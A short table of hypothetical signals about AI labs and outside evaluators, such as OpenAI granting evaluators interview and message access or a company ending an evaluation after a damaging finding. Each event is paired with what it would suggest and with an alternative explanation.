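| OpenAI lets evaluators choose whom to interview and search relevant messages by 30 June 2027 | It is honouring Altman's promise | California or Congress demanded it |
| Apollo or Transluce reports that OpenAI refused important requests | Altman promised more than OpenAI was willing to give | The requests posed real security risks |
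| Accenture publishes serious criticism of Anthropic and keeps its access | Anthropic's pledge works despite the commercial ties | The criticism concerned something Anthropic had already decided to change |
| Either company ends an evaluation soon after a damaging finding | It welcomed evaluators only while they were useful to it | The agreed period had ended |
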